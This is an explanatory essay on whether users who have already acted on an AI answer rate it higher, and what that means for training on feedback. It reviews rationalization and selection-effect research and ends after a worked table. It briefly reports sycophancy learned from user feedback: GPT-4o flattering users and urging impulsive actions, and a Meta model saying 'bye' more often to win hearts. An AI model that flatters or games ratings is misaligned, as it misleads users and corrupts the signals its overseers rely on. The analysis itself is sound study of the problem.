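# Post-Decision Rationalization in User Feedback on AI Answers

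## How ratings are collected and when users have already decided

Post-decision rationalization is the tendency to judge an option more favourably because one has already chosen it or acted on it. For example, someone who has just bought a car finds more to like in it and less in the one they passed over. This matters for AI because the companies behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude invite users to rate answers and may use those ratings to train later models. Some users have already acted on an answer when they rate it, by sending the email, buying the laptop or taking the job. If acting on an answer raises its rating, training on these ratings will favour answers that people have acted on, and some of those answers will be poor.

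### From a click to a training signal

Developers collect judgements in several forms. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button records a yes or no for a single answer. On a satisfaction scale, users give a number, often from one to five. In a pairwise comparison, they choose the better of two answers to the same question and sometimes mark how much better it is. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly train on comparisons and often keep only which answer won, even when people can mark degrees of preference. Both answers may be wrong, but the label records only which one was preferred.

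Behaviour can also serve as a rating. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes a programming plugin that counts pressing Tab to take a suggestion as acceptance and ten seconds without a press as rejection. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a larger system at Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor turns users' responses to the coding model Composer into rewards, and checks new versions by whether the model's edits stay in the codebase and whether users send dissatisfied follow-ups. Here the action and the rating are almost the same event. An edit may stay in the codebase because it is good, or because the programmer has since written other code on top of it.

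Suppose a nurse asks an assistant whether to take a job at another hospital, and the assistant gives her two answers to compare. Answer A recommends accepting, while answer B recommends asking for more money and a week to think. She picks A.

That choice goes to a reward model, a model that learns from human judgements to score outputs. It reads the conversation and an answer and produces one number. Say it currently gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 0.4. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the difference between the scores into the probability that a person prefers A:

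$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

With a difference of 0.6, the probability is about 0.65. Only the difference matters, so scores of 11.0 and 10.4 would give the same probability. Training then applies a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of how Meta trains its chat characters, gives the same formula. The penalty for the nurse's choice of A is about 0.44; if she had picked B, it would have been about 1.04. To reduce the penalty, training adjusts the reward model so that A's score rises relative to B's. The adjustment is larger when the model gave the actual choice a lower probability.

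In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) had their model write four answers to each prompt and trained it on the selected one, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The reward model's score stands in for the nurse's judgement on questions she never saw, and it also reflects whatever besides the answer's quality influenced her click.

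Thumbs and emoji reactions rate one answer without comparing it to another, so they need a different loss. Han and colleagues, also at Meta, trained a classifier on a million examples to predict whether a user would put a heart on an answer, counting answers without a heart as negatives. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly. When the team weighted this score heavily in training, the model drew 28% more hearts in a live test, and the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. The classifier had learned when people tend to rate as well as what they like, and the assistant learned both from it.

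### The GPT-4o episode

OpenAI has documented one case in which it used thumbs data to train a model with hundreds of millions of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The next day it began fully restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

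In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI confirmed that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models, and blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs data. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, and because several changes were made at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data.

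User reactions also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side choices and their patterns of use. The results looked good, so the company launched the model even though some expert testers had said it felt slightly off.

The episode shows that thumbs data has entered training and helped decide which models are released, but it is much weaker evidence about rationalization. Flattery can win a thumbs-up from someone who has done nothing with the answer, and OpenAI published no figures on what raters had done before they clicked. OpenAI did say that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, and that is the kind of advice people act on.

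OpenAI seems to have relied on user choices well beyond one bad update. The Wall Street Journal reported in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. The Journal also reported that engineers kept using such signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

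OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It gave no details. Asking for ratings later is a sensible response to flattery, though a user who rates advice after a month will know more about how it turned out but will also have committed more to it.

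Developers still use ratings to improve their models. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if users who have opted out of training give a thumbs up or down, the company may still train on the whole conversation. Under Anthropic's terms for business customers, a thumbs up or down lets the company store the conversation for up to five years and possibly train on it, according to *Is my data used for model training?* The conversation shows what the user did after reading the answer only if she typed it into the chat. Developers also use complaints to test models. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that the default model of May 2026 made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

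Nie and colleagues at Meta have been the most candid about the limits of the signal. They concluded that models of user reactions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, and used them only to help rank candidate answers when selecting training data. This was partly because users often skipped the thumbs-up on early clarifying questions and gave it to the final, concrete answer, or at the end of the conversation, when people tend to exchange pleasantries.

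### One decision, from question to result

The nurse's case shows why timing matters for an answer that someone acts on. Suppose this time the assistant gives her a single answer recommending that she take the job. She reads it on Monday evening. On Tuesday, after some more questions, she decides to follow it. On Wednesday she signs the contract and resigns from her old job. Three months into the new job, she knows what the shifts, the pay and the manager are like. A developer could ask her for a rating at any of these points.

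| When the request comes | What she knows | What she has committed |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, after reading | The answer and her own circumstances | A few minutes |
| Tuesday, after deciding | Much the same | A private choice that she can still reverse |
| Wednesday, after signing and resigning | Much the same, plus perhaps a warm reply from the new hospital | Her old job and her word to a new employer |
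| Three months into the job | How the job has turned out | All of that, and three months of work |

On Wednesday the answer became an acted-on answer, one that the user has followed, sent, or based a purchase or further work on before rating it. Its text had not changed since Monday, and she had learned almost nothing more about the job. If her rating rose over those two days, the quality of the advice is unlikely to explain why.

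After three months, the comparison is harder to interpret. She can now give a hindsight rating, which is a rating given after seeing real or simulated results, and she has facts she lacked before. But results also depend on luck, since sound advice can still lead her to a hospital that closes the ward in her second month.

An immediate rating, given at the end of an interaction before its results are known, can fall in any of the first three rows. If the nurse returns to the same chat on Wednesday, has the assistant draft her resignation letter, sends it and then clicks thumbs-up, the developer receives a click that looks just like Monday's. How often this happens is unclear. The late clustering that Meta's researchers saw makes it plausible, though they studied social chat with fictional characters, where people make fewer decisions.

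### Why commitment might change a judgement

Psychologists have proposed several sources for post-decision rationalization. Choice-supportive bias is the tendency to remember or judge a chosen option as better than it was, and a rejected one as worse. By the summer the nurse may recall that the assistant weighed the longer commute carefully, when it gave the commute half a sentence. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts, here "I resigned on this advice" and "this advice was thin". She cannot easily take back the resignation, so it is easier to relieve the discomfort by thinking better of the advice.

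The remaining candidate is the effort a user has already put in. Someone who spent three evenings refining prompts may value the result more because she worked for it, which psychologists call effort justification. She might also keep working from the same answer when a fresh start would serve her better, because she has already put in effort she cannot recover (the sunk cost effect). Effort can have these effects before she has decided anything, so they can appear as early as Monday.

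Applying all of this to ratings of AI takes an extra step, because the nurse chose a job but is rating advice about it. She could defend her decision and still think the answer was mediocre, or even take pride in having seen further than it did. Her commitment would inflate the rating only if her approval of the decision extended to the answer that recommended it. This step is smaller when she chose the answer itself, as with a cover letter she sends under her own name. If she had rejected the advice and stayed in her current job, the same tendency should make her rate it lower.

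Paid annotators, unlike users, rarely act on the answers they choose. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models. These workers follow written guidelines and choose between answers all day, and in longer conversations the chat usually continues from the answer they picked, so any effect of choosing could still influence them. But an annotator who prefers "accept the offer" does not then resign from a job, as a user might, so evidence from annotation is a poor guide to what happens after a real commitment. Han and colleagues argue for training on users' reactions because annotators may not share everyday users' priorities. Their argument is reasonable, but the switch also brings in raters who have a personal stake in the answer.

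Answers that users have acted on may get higher ratings than the rest. One view is that choosing and acting on an answer raise its rating above what it deserves. Another is that users act on answers they already think are better, a selection effect that would produce the gap even if acting changed nobody's mind. A third is that ratings are too high before anyone acts, when an answer only has to sound right, and that results then bring them down.

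## The view that choosing and acting raise the rating

The view that choosing or acting on an answer raises its rating is based on about seventy years of experiments, almost none of which involve AI. Participants chose toasters, records, holidays, snacks and horses. The results are a good reason to take the idea seriously, but they are better evidence of how people see the option they chose than of how they see whoever recommended it.

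### Rate, choose, rate again

Jack Brehm reported the standard experiment in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* in 1956. He recruited 225 women from psychology classes at the University of Minnesota and told them that they were doing consumer research and would be paid with a product. Each student inspected eight products, including a toaster, a desk lamp, a stopwatch and a portable radio, and rated each one's desirability from 1 to 8.

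The experimenter then told her that there were not enough of the popular articles to go round, so she could choose one of two assigned to her by a random list. No such list existed, and Brehm picked the pair using her ratings. She had rated one article fairly high, at about 5 to 7, and the other either slightly lower (by half a point to a point and a half) or much lower (by two or three points). As soon as she chose, the experimenter boxed the article, tied the box with string and put it with her belongings, so that she would believe it was hers.

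Finally she rated all eight articles again, with the objects out of sight. The experimenter said the manufacturers wanted to know how opinions changed once a shopper had left the store. He handed her the scales one at a time, to make it harder to copy her earlier marks from memory.

After a close choice, the chosen article's rating rose by 0.26 points and the rejected one's fell by 0.66, so the gap between them grew by 0.92. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives. After an easy choice, the gap grew by 0.62. These figures exclude the change Brehm expected from rating articles twice, which he estimated from articles that nobody had to choose between. In the close choices, most of the change came from students lowering their ratings of the article they had rejected. This matters for AI feedback because a thumbs-up button collects an opinion only about the answer the user kept.

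Brehm also gave 30 students an item without letting them choose. Their ratings of it did not change after he corrected for drift, so owning an item was not enough to raise its rating. Other students read invented research reports, with good and bad points about both items, between choosing and rating again. He expected the reports to give them more material for justifying their choice, but the reports did not increase the spread, which was 0.79 after a close choice and 0.11 after an easy one.

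Brehm left out 48 students who had picked the article they rated lower, though he checked that excluding them did not produce his main result. A more serious problem is that a choice also reveals what a person preferred all along, so the gap between the ratings of the chosen and rejected articles would widen somewhat even if choosing changed nothing.

### Discomfort or inference

Brehm was testing a theory by his adviser, Leon Festinger. Festinger (1962), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, describes someone who has chosen between two attractive options and cannot take the choice back. Her knowledge of the choice now conflicts with every good point of the option she rejected and every flaw in the one she chose. Festinger compared this dissonance to hunger, which also pushes people to relieve it. She reduces the dissonance by playing down the flaws of the option she chose and finding new ones in the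 option she gave up.

The psychologist Daryl Bem offered a rival account in 1967, self-perception theory, which does not depend on discomfort. People often have only a vague idea of how much they like something, so they work it out from their own behaviour, much as an onlooker would. The student concludes that she must like the lamp because she took it. When asked on Wednesday what she thought of the assistant's answer, the nurse might reason that it must have been good because she gave up a job over it.

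The two theories make almost the same predictions, and decades of experiments have not settled which is right. However, Festinger's account applies best to someone who noticed flaws in the answer and acted on it anyway, since a user who saw none has little to explain away. Bem's applies best to someone who never formed much of an opinion. A quick thumbs-up on a chat answer often looks more like Bem's case. If he is right, ratings could rise after users act on an answer, even if none of them feel uneasy.

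### Choices that could not reflect taste

To show that choosing itself changes opinions, researchers need choices that are unrelated to what people already like. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, obtained such choices by deceiving their 21 participants. Participants first rated, from 1 to 6, how happy they would be to spend next year's holiday at each of 80 destinations. The researchers then told them that the names of two destinations would flash on the screen for two milliseconds, too briefly to see consciously, and asked them to press a key for the one they preferred. To make this believable, the researchers showed everyone a scientific article from the same laboratory on subliminal decisions.

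The participant saw only strings of symbols before she pressed a key. The screen then showed two destinations, usually ones she had rated equally, with a star above the one she had supposedly picked. She then rated all 80 destinations again. Ratings of the starred destinations went up, while ratings of the others stayed the same. Her tastes could not have determined which destinations got a star, because she had seen no names when she pressed the key.

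In two further experiments, with 19 and 20 people, the computer picked the destination and participants pressed a key only to show which one it had picked. Their ratings did not change, so people apparently had to believe the choice was theirs for it to affect their ratings.

The effect in this study was not large. Ratings of chosen destinations rose by a statistically significant amount, but the difference between chosen and rejected destinations, the measure Brehm used, did not reach the usual threshold for significance. The choices were also hypothetical, and Sharot and colleagues accept that real consequences might change the result.

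Replications have had mixed results. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* (2013) reports the same pattern with faces, with ratings rising for chosen faces and holding steady for rejected ones. *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* (2017) reports no shift among 44 people who chose blindly between landscape pictures, and notes that the effect is generally small. A similar experiment had four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys choose blindly, but *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a review of these methods, describes flaws that make the experiment's results hard to interpret.

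In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) found a much bigger shift by reversing people's choices. They asked 40 participants to point to the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had just rejected. Participants explained why they preferred it and then rated both faces. They noticed at most a third of the swaps, even counting cases where they mentioned something odd only when questioned at the end. This failure to notice is called choice blindness.

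The participants then chose again from the same pairs, this time with no swaps. If their first choice had not been swapped, they picked the same face 93% of the time. If it had been swapped, they picked their original face 57% of the time. When they had missed the swap, that figure was 44%, so they more often chose the face they had first rejected. The change also showed when they rated every face separately at the end. On a ten-point scale, they rated the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points higher than the other if there had been no swap, and 0.2 points higher if there had been one.

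The researchers tested whether people like a face more after looking at it for longer. They had 20 other participants hold a face for ten seconds, knowing that they had rejected it. This group went back to their original choice 78% of the time, compared with about 62% for a group that had been through the card trick. Looking longer may have had a little effect, but participants' belief that they had chosen the face mattered more.

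The final ratings differed by about 0.7 standard deviations depending on which face participants thought they had chosen. Johansson and colleagues compare this with an average of about 0.26 across four studies that avoid the flaw in Brehm's design. The effect may be larger in the card trick partly because participants had to explain their supposed choice aloud, and the researchers cannot separate the effect of explaining the choice from the effect of believing they had made it. Explaining could also affect ratings when a feedback form asks what was good about an answer, because the user then has to argue for it.

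The same researchers lean towards Bem's account. In related work, they measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise or mental effort. The pupils did not widen when people missed a swap, so if those people felt any dissonance, this measure did not detect it.

### Remembering a better answer

A person who rates an answer weeks later may be rating a memory of it. In *Choice-Supportive Source Monitoring* (2000), Mara Mather and Marcia Johnson found that when people recalled two options they had chosen between, they tended to attribute good features to the one they chose, including some that had belonged to the other, and bad features to the one they rejected. Older adults did this more than younger ones.

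Lind, Visentini and colleagues sorted such errors into four kinds in their 2017 review, *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*. Suppose the nurse had asked two assistants for advice and followed the one that told her to accept the job. She might remember that this assistant warned her about night shifts, when the other one did. She might also recall its salary estimate as more accurate than it was, forget that it got the notice period wrong, or remember a piece of good advice that neither assistant gave. The evidence is stronger for some of these errors than for others, and researchers still disagree about whether people distort the facts themselves and whether a longer delay makes the errors worse.

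What people believe they chose also affects how they remember the options. Linda Henkel and Mather gave people hypothetical choices, such as one between two used cars, and a week later told them which option they had picked. Participants remembered that option more favourably, even when the researchers had named the wrong one. A follow-up survey that begins by reminding the user that she took the assistant's advice could therefore affect her answer before she has reread anything.

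Unlike a used car's condition at the time of sale, the full text of an AI chat is usually still available when the user rates it. A user who rereads the chat first can correct most of these errors, but she probably will not reread it if the app asks for a star rating in a notification three months later.

### Bettors, shoppers and voters

People have little at stake in laboratory choices. In the best-known study with real money, Robert Knox and James Inkster asked people at a racetrack in 1968 how likely their horse was to win. People who had just placed a bet were more optimistic than those about to place one (Brownstein, 2003, *The effects of coherence-based reasoning on betting decisions*), even though placing the bet did not improve the horse's chances.

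Walker, Arrowood and Younger (1977), in *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair*, repeated the study at the Canadian National Exhibition and got the same result. Their subjects were about to play, or had just committed to playing, games of pure chance. The setting was useful because players cannot learn anything about their odds by thinking about a game of chance. Stevick, Martin and Showalter (1991), in *Importance of Decision and Postdecision Dissonance*, returned to the racetrack with 129 bettors in Charleston, West Virginia, and again found that people were more confident after betting than before.

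These betting studies are closer to acting on an AI's answer than the toaster studies are, because the person commits money to a prediction and then judges it. Their weakness is that they compared different people before and after the bet. Anyone who lost their nerve and left the queue could be in the "before" group but never in the "after" group, which would make the second group look more confident even if betting had not changed anyone's confidence.

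Buyers may also seek reassurance. In 1957 Danuta Ehrlich and colleagues reported that people who had recently bought a car read more advertisements for that car than for models they had considered and rejected. They did not measure ratings, but their finding suggests how a buyer's opinion of a product could keep rising after the purchase. Brown and Feinberg (2003) write in *Bolstering* that consumer researchers have often found people raising their opinion of products they chose, in extreme cases enough to reverse their order of preference.

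More recent evidence from shops is larger in scale but harder to interpret. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (Hornsby and Love, 2020) cites a study of 283,000 British shoppers, who became more likely to repeat a choice the more often they had already repeated it. This could be because choosing a product made them like it more, but it could also be because they were buying out of habit or had found a product they enjoyed.

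Hornsby and Love's own experiments are more relevant to the weak step in the case for AI ratings, which is whether approval of a decision extends to the advice behind it. Participants voted for one of two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. The candidates then revealed a view on a serious subject such as abortion or immigration. Participants became more likely to agree with their chosen candidate's view, whether it was traditionally left-wing or right-wing, even though it had played no part in their choice.

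The pair built a mathematical model of how this could happen. A person's tastes are a point in a space whose dimensions are the features of the options. She scores each option by how close it is to that point, giving more weight to the features she attends to:

$$a_i = -\gamma \sqrt{\sum_j w_j (o_{ij} - p_j)^2}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is how much of feature $j$ option $i$ has, $p_j$ is her preferred amount, $w_j$ is her attention to that feature, and $\gamma$ sets how picky she is. When there are two options, the Bradley–Terry formula turns their scores into the probability of each choice. After she chooses, her preferred amounts and attention shift to make that choice more likely next time. The same penalty used to train reward models drives this shift, with her own choices as the training data.

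Hornsby and Love simulated 10,000 such choices between two kinds of option, starting from neutral tastes. A few chance picks at the start produced a strong, lasting preference for one kind. If people form preferences this way, a user who happens to act on a few long, confident answers could come to like such answers, including ones she never acts on. Nobody appears to have tested this with AI answers, and the simulation shows only that the mechanism could work.

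### Opinions that shift before the choice

Festinger concluded that people start to rationalize once a decision is over and its outcome is clear, not while they are still deciding. His evidence was an experiment by Jon Jecker at Stanford. Jecker had high school girls rate 12 hit records, choose one of two that they found moderately attractive, and rate all 12 again. He told all of them that there was a slight chance they would get both. One group rated the records again before learning whether they would, a second after receiving both, and a third after receiving only the one they chose. The ratings spread apart only in the third group.

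Later researchers measured opinions during the decision and found them already changing. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, had 178 people rate 100 snacks and then choose between 50 pairs of them. One group chose in the usual way, by clicking on a picture. Another chose by setting a slider for each snack in the pair, which recorded ratings at the moment of choice. A third group set the sliders and then clicked. Afterwards everyone rated all the snacks again. The ratings of the two snacks in a pair had already spread apart at the moment of choice, and by the final round they had moved partway back towards their original values.

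Brownstein found something similar with a simulated horse race in which the same people gave every rating. They estimated each horse's chances three times before betting and once just after. Their rating of the horse they eventually backed rose over the first three estimates and again after the bet. He attributes this to the way facts and beliefs support or undermine one another while a person thinks. One good fact about a horse makes it seem likelier to win, which makes its other strengths look more convincing and a rival's strengths less so. This builds up for as long as the person keeps thinking, and in Brownstein's studies it happened even among people who did not expect to bet.

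Jecker's result is hard to reconcile with these findings, because the girls who were still waiting to learn what they would get showed almost no change. Some of the early shift may have faded before they rated the records again, but Lee and Holyoak found that part of it lasted, and that part should have shown up in the girls' ratings. Brownstein's study of bettors suggests a compromise, in which opinions shift during the decision and committing to it shifts them further.

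The early shift is not necessarily a bias. Lee and Daunizeau (2020), in *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, argue that people facing a hard choice look more closely at both options and end up with better estimates of what they like. They had 123 people rate sweet snacks and report their confidence in each rating. Among those who made their choices between the two rounds of rating, the spread was larger for snacks they had been less sure about and for choices they felt confident in, as expected if people were working out their preferences. If they were easing their doubts about a poor choice, the spread should have been largest for the choices they felt least confident in.

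Choosing still made some difference to the ratings. The average spread was 5.0 points when people chose after the first round and before the second, and 2.6 points when they chose after both. The extra 2.4 points could come from rationalizing, looking harder, or both.

For AI feedback, a rating taken before the user acts is therefore not a reliable baseline. The nurse may still be neutral when she finishes reading on Monday, but by Tuesday lunchtime she may lean towards accepting and so already find the answer more convincing. A developer who compares her Tuesday and Wednesday ratings will miss any change that happened while she was making up her mind. If that early shift has partly faded by Wednesday, he might even see her rating fall and conclude that acting has no effect. The best baseline would be a rating taken before she starts to weigh the decision, but for many questions no such moment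 exists, because people often ask an assistant about something they have already half decided.

### Which acted-on answers should gain most

If this view is right, ratings should rise most when the user acted freely and the decision was close, mattered, and cannot be undone. The evidence is stronger for some of these four conditions than for others.

Freedom of choice has the best support. Besides the contrast between blind choices and computer choices, the evidence includes an experiment by Festinger and James Carlsmith. Students spent an hour on a dull task and then, at the experimenter's request, told the next participant that it had been fun. Those who received $1 for this later rated the task higher than those who received $20. The students paid $20 had a good reason for saying what they did, so they had no need to change their minds about the task. Arthur Cohen paid people between 50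 cents and $10 to write essays against their own opinions, and the smaller payments changed opinions most.

An employee whose company makes her send the assistant's drafts is like the $20 students, because she can blame the policy if a draft is poor. A freelancer who chose to send the same draft to a client can't blame a policy, so her rating should rise more. The rating of a user who recommends an answer to a friend without being asked should also rise more.

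Close choices produced more spreading in Brehm's experiment, although the difference was clear only among students who had read the research reports. By accident, Brehm had offered 30 students a choice between two similar things, such as a toaster and a sandwich grill. When two such articles were close in her ratings, a student was more likely to say that the choice was difficult but less likely to change her ratings afterwards. Brehm reasoned that the chooser gives up very little when both options have the same good points. His numbers were small and the difference was not statistically reliable. The finding matters for chat assistants because two answers that one model writes to the same prompt often share most of their content. Picking between two near-identical cover letters should change opinions much less than picking between "accept the job" and "ask for more money".

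The evidence that a decision's importance matters is weaker. Stevick and colleagues tested this directly by comparing bets above and below $5 and found no significant link between bet size and the bettor's confidence, perhaps because the stakes were too small. But Brownstein found that opinions shifted more before the decision when people expected to bet for a chance at real money. They also shifted more among people who knew more about racing, which he attributes to experts having stronger connections between the things they know. So there is no reason to assume that a lawyer who acts on an assistant's legal advice will rate it more neutrally than a layperson would.

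The main evidence on reversibility comes from a photography course described in *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002). The researchers taught 64 Harvard students to print two photographs that meant something to them, then asked them to give one up. Some students had to make a final choice. Others had a few days to swap, and the experimenter promised to phone them before sending the other print to England. The researchers emailed the students two and nine days after the darkroom session to ask how they felt about their prints.

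Students who could change their minds liked their prints less than those who could not. A separate group, who only predicted how they would feel, expected the option to make no difference. In a follow-up with art posters, most people said they would rather have the option, even though it made people less satisfied. Gilbert and Ebert argue that people keep judging a thing critically while they can still return it, and start making the best of it once they cannot. They admit that dissonance theory could also have explained the opposite result, because someone who could swap and decides not to has, in a sense, chosen twice.

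Many uses of an assistant have a clear point of no return. A user can change an email until it is sent and return a laptop until the return period ends. If Gilbert and Ebert are right, a user who has sent a draft should rate it higher than a user who has the same draft but hasn't sent it.

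## The view that people act on answers they already like

Someone who sends an assistant's draft to a client probably thought well of it before she sent it. If she had found it clumsy, she would have rewritten it. If she later rates it highly, sending it may not have changed her opinion. In a developer's logs, this selection effect looks the same as rationalization.

In 2010 two researchers argued that psychologists' studies still had this problem, even though participants rated everything before choosing as well as after.

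### Why ratings spread when nobody changes their mind

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, start from the fact that a single rating is a rough measure of preference. Suppose Jane and John each rank fifteen posters, and both put poster A seventh and poster B ninth. When asked to choose between the two, Jane takes A and John takes B. John's choice suggests that he never preferred A by as much as his ranking implied, and perhaps did not prefer it at all. He may have ranked it in a hurry or barely looked at it. When they rank the posters again, John is therefore more likely than Jane to move B up and A down. For both of them, the chosen poster tends to gain on the rejected one, so a researcher would record spreading even though neither person's preferences have changed.

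The argument assumes only that ratings and choices both partly follow what people like, and that ratings do so imperfectly. Leaving out people like John, as Brehm left out 48 students, does not solve the problem, because everyone who remains is like Jane, while a comparison group that never chooses still includes people like John, whose ratings drift the other way.

Chen and Risen's clearest example is an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom. Four-year-olds chose between two stickers they seemed to like equally, then between the one they had rejected and a third they seemed to like as much. They took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time. The researchers had expected 50% if choosing made no difference, so they concluded that rejecting a sticker made children like it less. But children whose tastes never changed would also take the rejected sticker only about a third of the time. If a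 child picks sticker A over sticker B, there are three possible orders of preference among A, B and the third sticker, C: A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B. The child prefers C to B in two of those three.

Keise Izuma and Kou Murayama tested the argument with a simulation in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*. They gave simulated people fixed true preferences for 80 items, added random noise to produce a first rating on a ten-point scale, and paired items with equal ratings. The simulated people usually chose the item with the higher true preference, then rated everything again with new noise. Across 10,000 runs, chosen items received higher second ratings than rejected ones, even though choices could not change preferences in the simulation.

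The simulation also reproduced two patterns that fit dissonance theory. Close choices produced spreading and easy ones produced almost none, because an easy choice adds little information to the first ratings. When both items were attractive, most of the spreading came from a drop in the rejected item's rating. High first ratings are partly due to chance, so they tend to fall the second time, but the chosen item's higher true value offsets this drop. Brehm's students also lowered their ratings of the rejected article more than they raised their ratings of the chosen one, but this doesn't show that they came to like the rejected article less.

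### Ranking twice before choosing

Chen and Risen wanted to measure how much spreading selection alone produces. They needed people whose choices they knew but whose second ratings those choices could not have influenced, so they had some participants choose last, an order researchers call rate-rate-choose. In one study, 80 students ranked fifteen postcard-sized art prints. Half of them then chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth, and ranked all fifteen again. The other half did the second ranking before making that choice.

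Students who chose before the second ranking showed a spread of 2.20 places, compared with 1.75 for those who chose after it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The students who chose last did not know they would face this pair, so they cannot have been preparing for the decision. They were not defending their first ranking either, because those who would later pick the ninth-ranked print had already moved it up. If Chen and Risen had followed Brehm's procedure of dropping the choosers who reversed their ranking and keeping everyone in the comparison group, they would have reported a significant effect of choosing.

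Each student made twelve choices and expected to receive only one of the chosen posters, so they may have had little to rationalize. Chen and Risen therefore ran another study, in which 100 students knew they would get the print they picked. The spread was 1.94 places for students who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it. The difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). If these estimates are right, about half of the spread came from selection and the rest from choosing.

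The same control casts doubt on a well-known result from Lieberman and colleagues. They had found spreading in people with amnesia, which suggested that people can rationalize a choice they don't remember. But the ratings of Chen and Risen's students who chose last also spread, before they had made a choice to rationalize. So there is little reason to expect users to inflate their rating of an answer they have forgotten acting on.

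Other researchers have since used the rate-rate-choose order. Izuma and Murayama report that a brain-imaging study by Izuma's group found more spreading after a choice than before one, but only with a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in the expected direction alone. Tali Sharot's group found a difference right after the choice but reported no significant one three years later. It is unclear whether any effect would last the three months between the nurse's decision and her hindsight rating.

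In 2012, Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tried another approach. They took two items that a person had rated equally and paired the first with something she had rated higher and the second with something she had rated lower. She would probably reject the first and choose the second, without ever comparing the two directly. The second item's rating rose relative to the first's, even when the researchers counted every pair regardless of what people picked. Counting every pair meant that the researchers' plan, rather than people's tastes, determined which item counted as chosen.

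### An error in the proof

Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that spreading must appear whenever their assumptions hold. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the proof is wrong. It incorrectly assumes that if someone first rates one option two points above another, the gap in her second ratings will also average two points. A large first gap is often partly noise, so the second gap tends to be smaller.

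Their counterexample uses two options, one with a true value of 1, 2 or 3 and the other with a true value of 2, 3 or 4. Noise can move a rating one point up or down. If someone first rates the options 0 and 5, their true values must be 1 and 4, so her second ratings will differ by three points on average, compared with five the first time.

This shrinkage can outweigh what the choice reveals. When first ratings were two points apart, spreading in the model was negative on average, meaning that the chosen option's rating fell relative to the rejected one's, even though people's preferences were fixed. When first ratings are equal, there is no gap to shrink, and Alós-Ferrer and Shi proved that spreading is then always positive for a broad family of models.

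Alós-Ferrer and Shi conclude that Brehm's design is flawed but that decades of positive results remain informative, because an artefact alone would often have produced negative results. This does not fully defend the older studies, because researchers usually offer close choices, where the artefact tends to be positive, and Alós-Ferrer and Shi concede that negative results may have gone unpublished. In Chen and Risen's study, for example, students chose between prints ranked two places apart, and the rankings spread apart before the students had chosen anything.

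### Why before-and-after ratings can mislead

Developers who compare ratings of AI answers face the same difficulty, as an invented example with simple numbers shows. Let $q$ be how good an answer really is for the user who receives it, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Her first impression is $q$ plus noise, which might come from her mood or the fluency of the prose. The noise also has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. She acts on the answer if her first impression is above 0. Her later rating is

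$$R = q + e + 0.3A$$

where $e$ is fresh noise with a mean of 0, and $A$ is 1 if she acted and 0 if she did not. Rationalization is real in this example, and it adds exactly 0.3.

First impressions have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The upper half of a bell curve averages 0.80 standard deviations above the middle, so users who act have an average first impression of 1.13. Quality and noise contribute equally to first impressions, so on average half of that, 0.56, comes from quality. For users who do not act, the figures are −1.13 and −0.56.

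| Users | Average first impression | Average later rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on the answer | 1.13 | 0.86 | −0.26 |
| Did not act | −1.13 | −0.56 | +0.56 |

(Rounding accounts for small discrepancies.)

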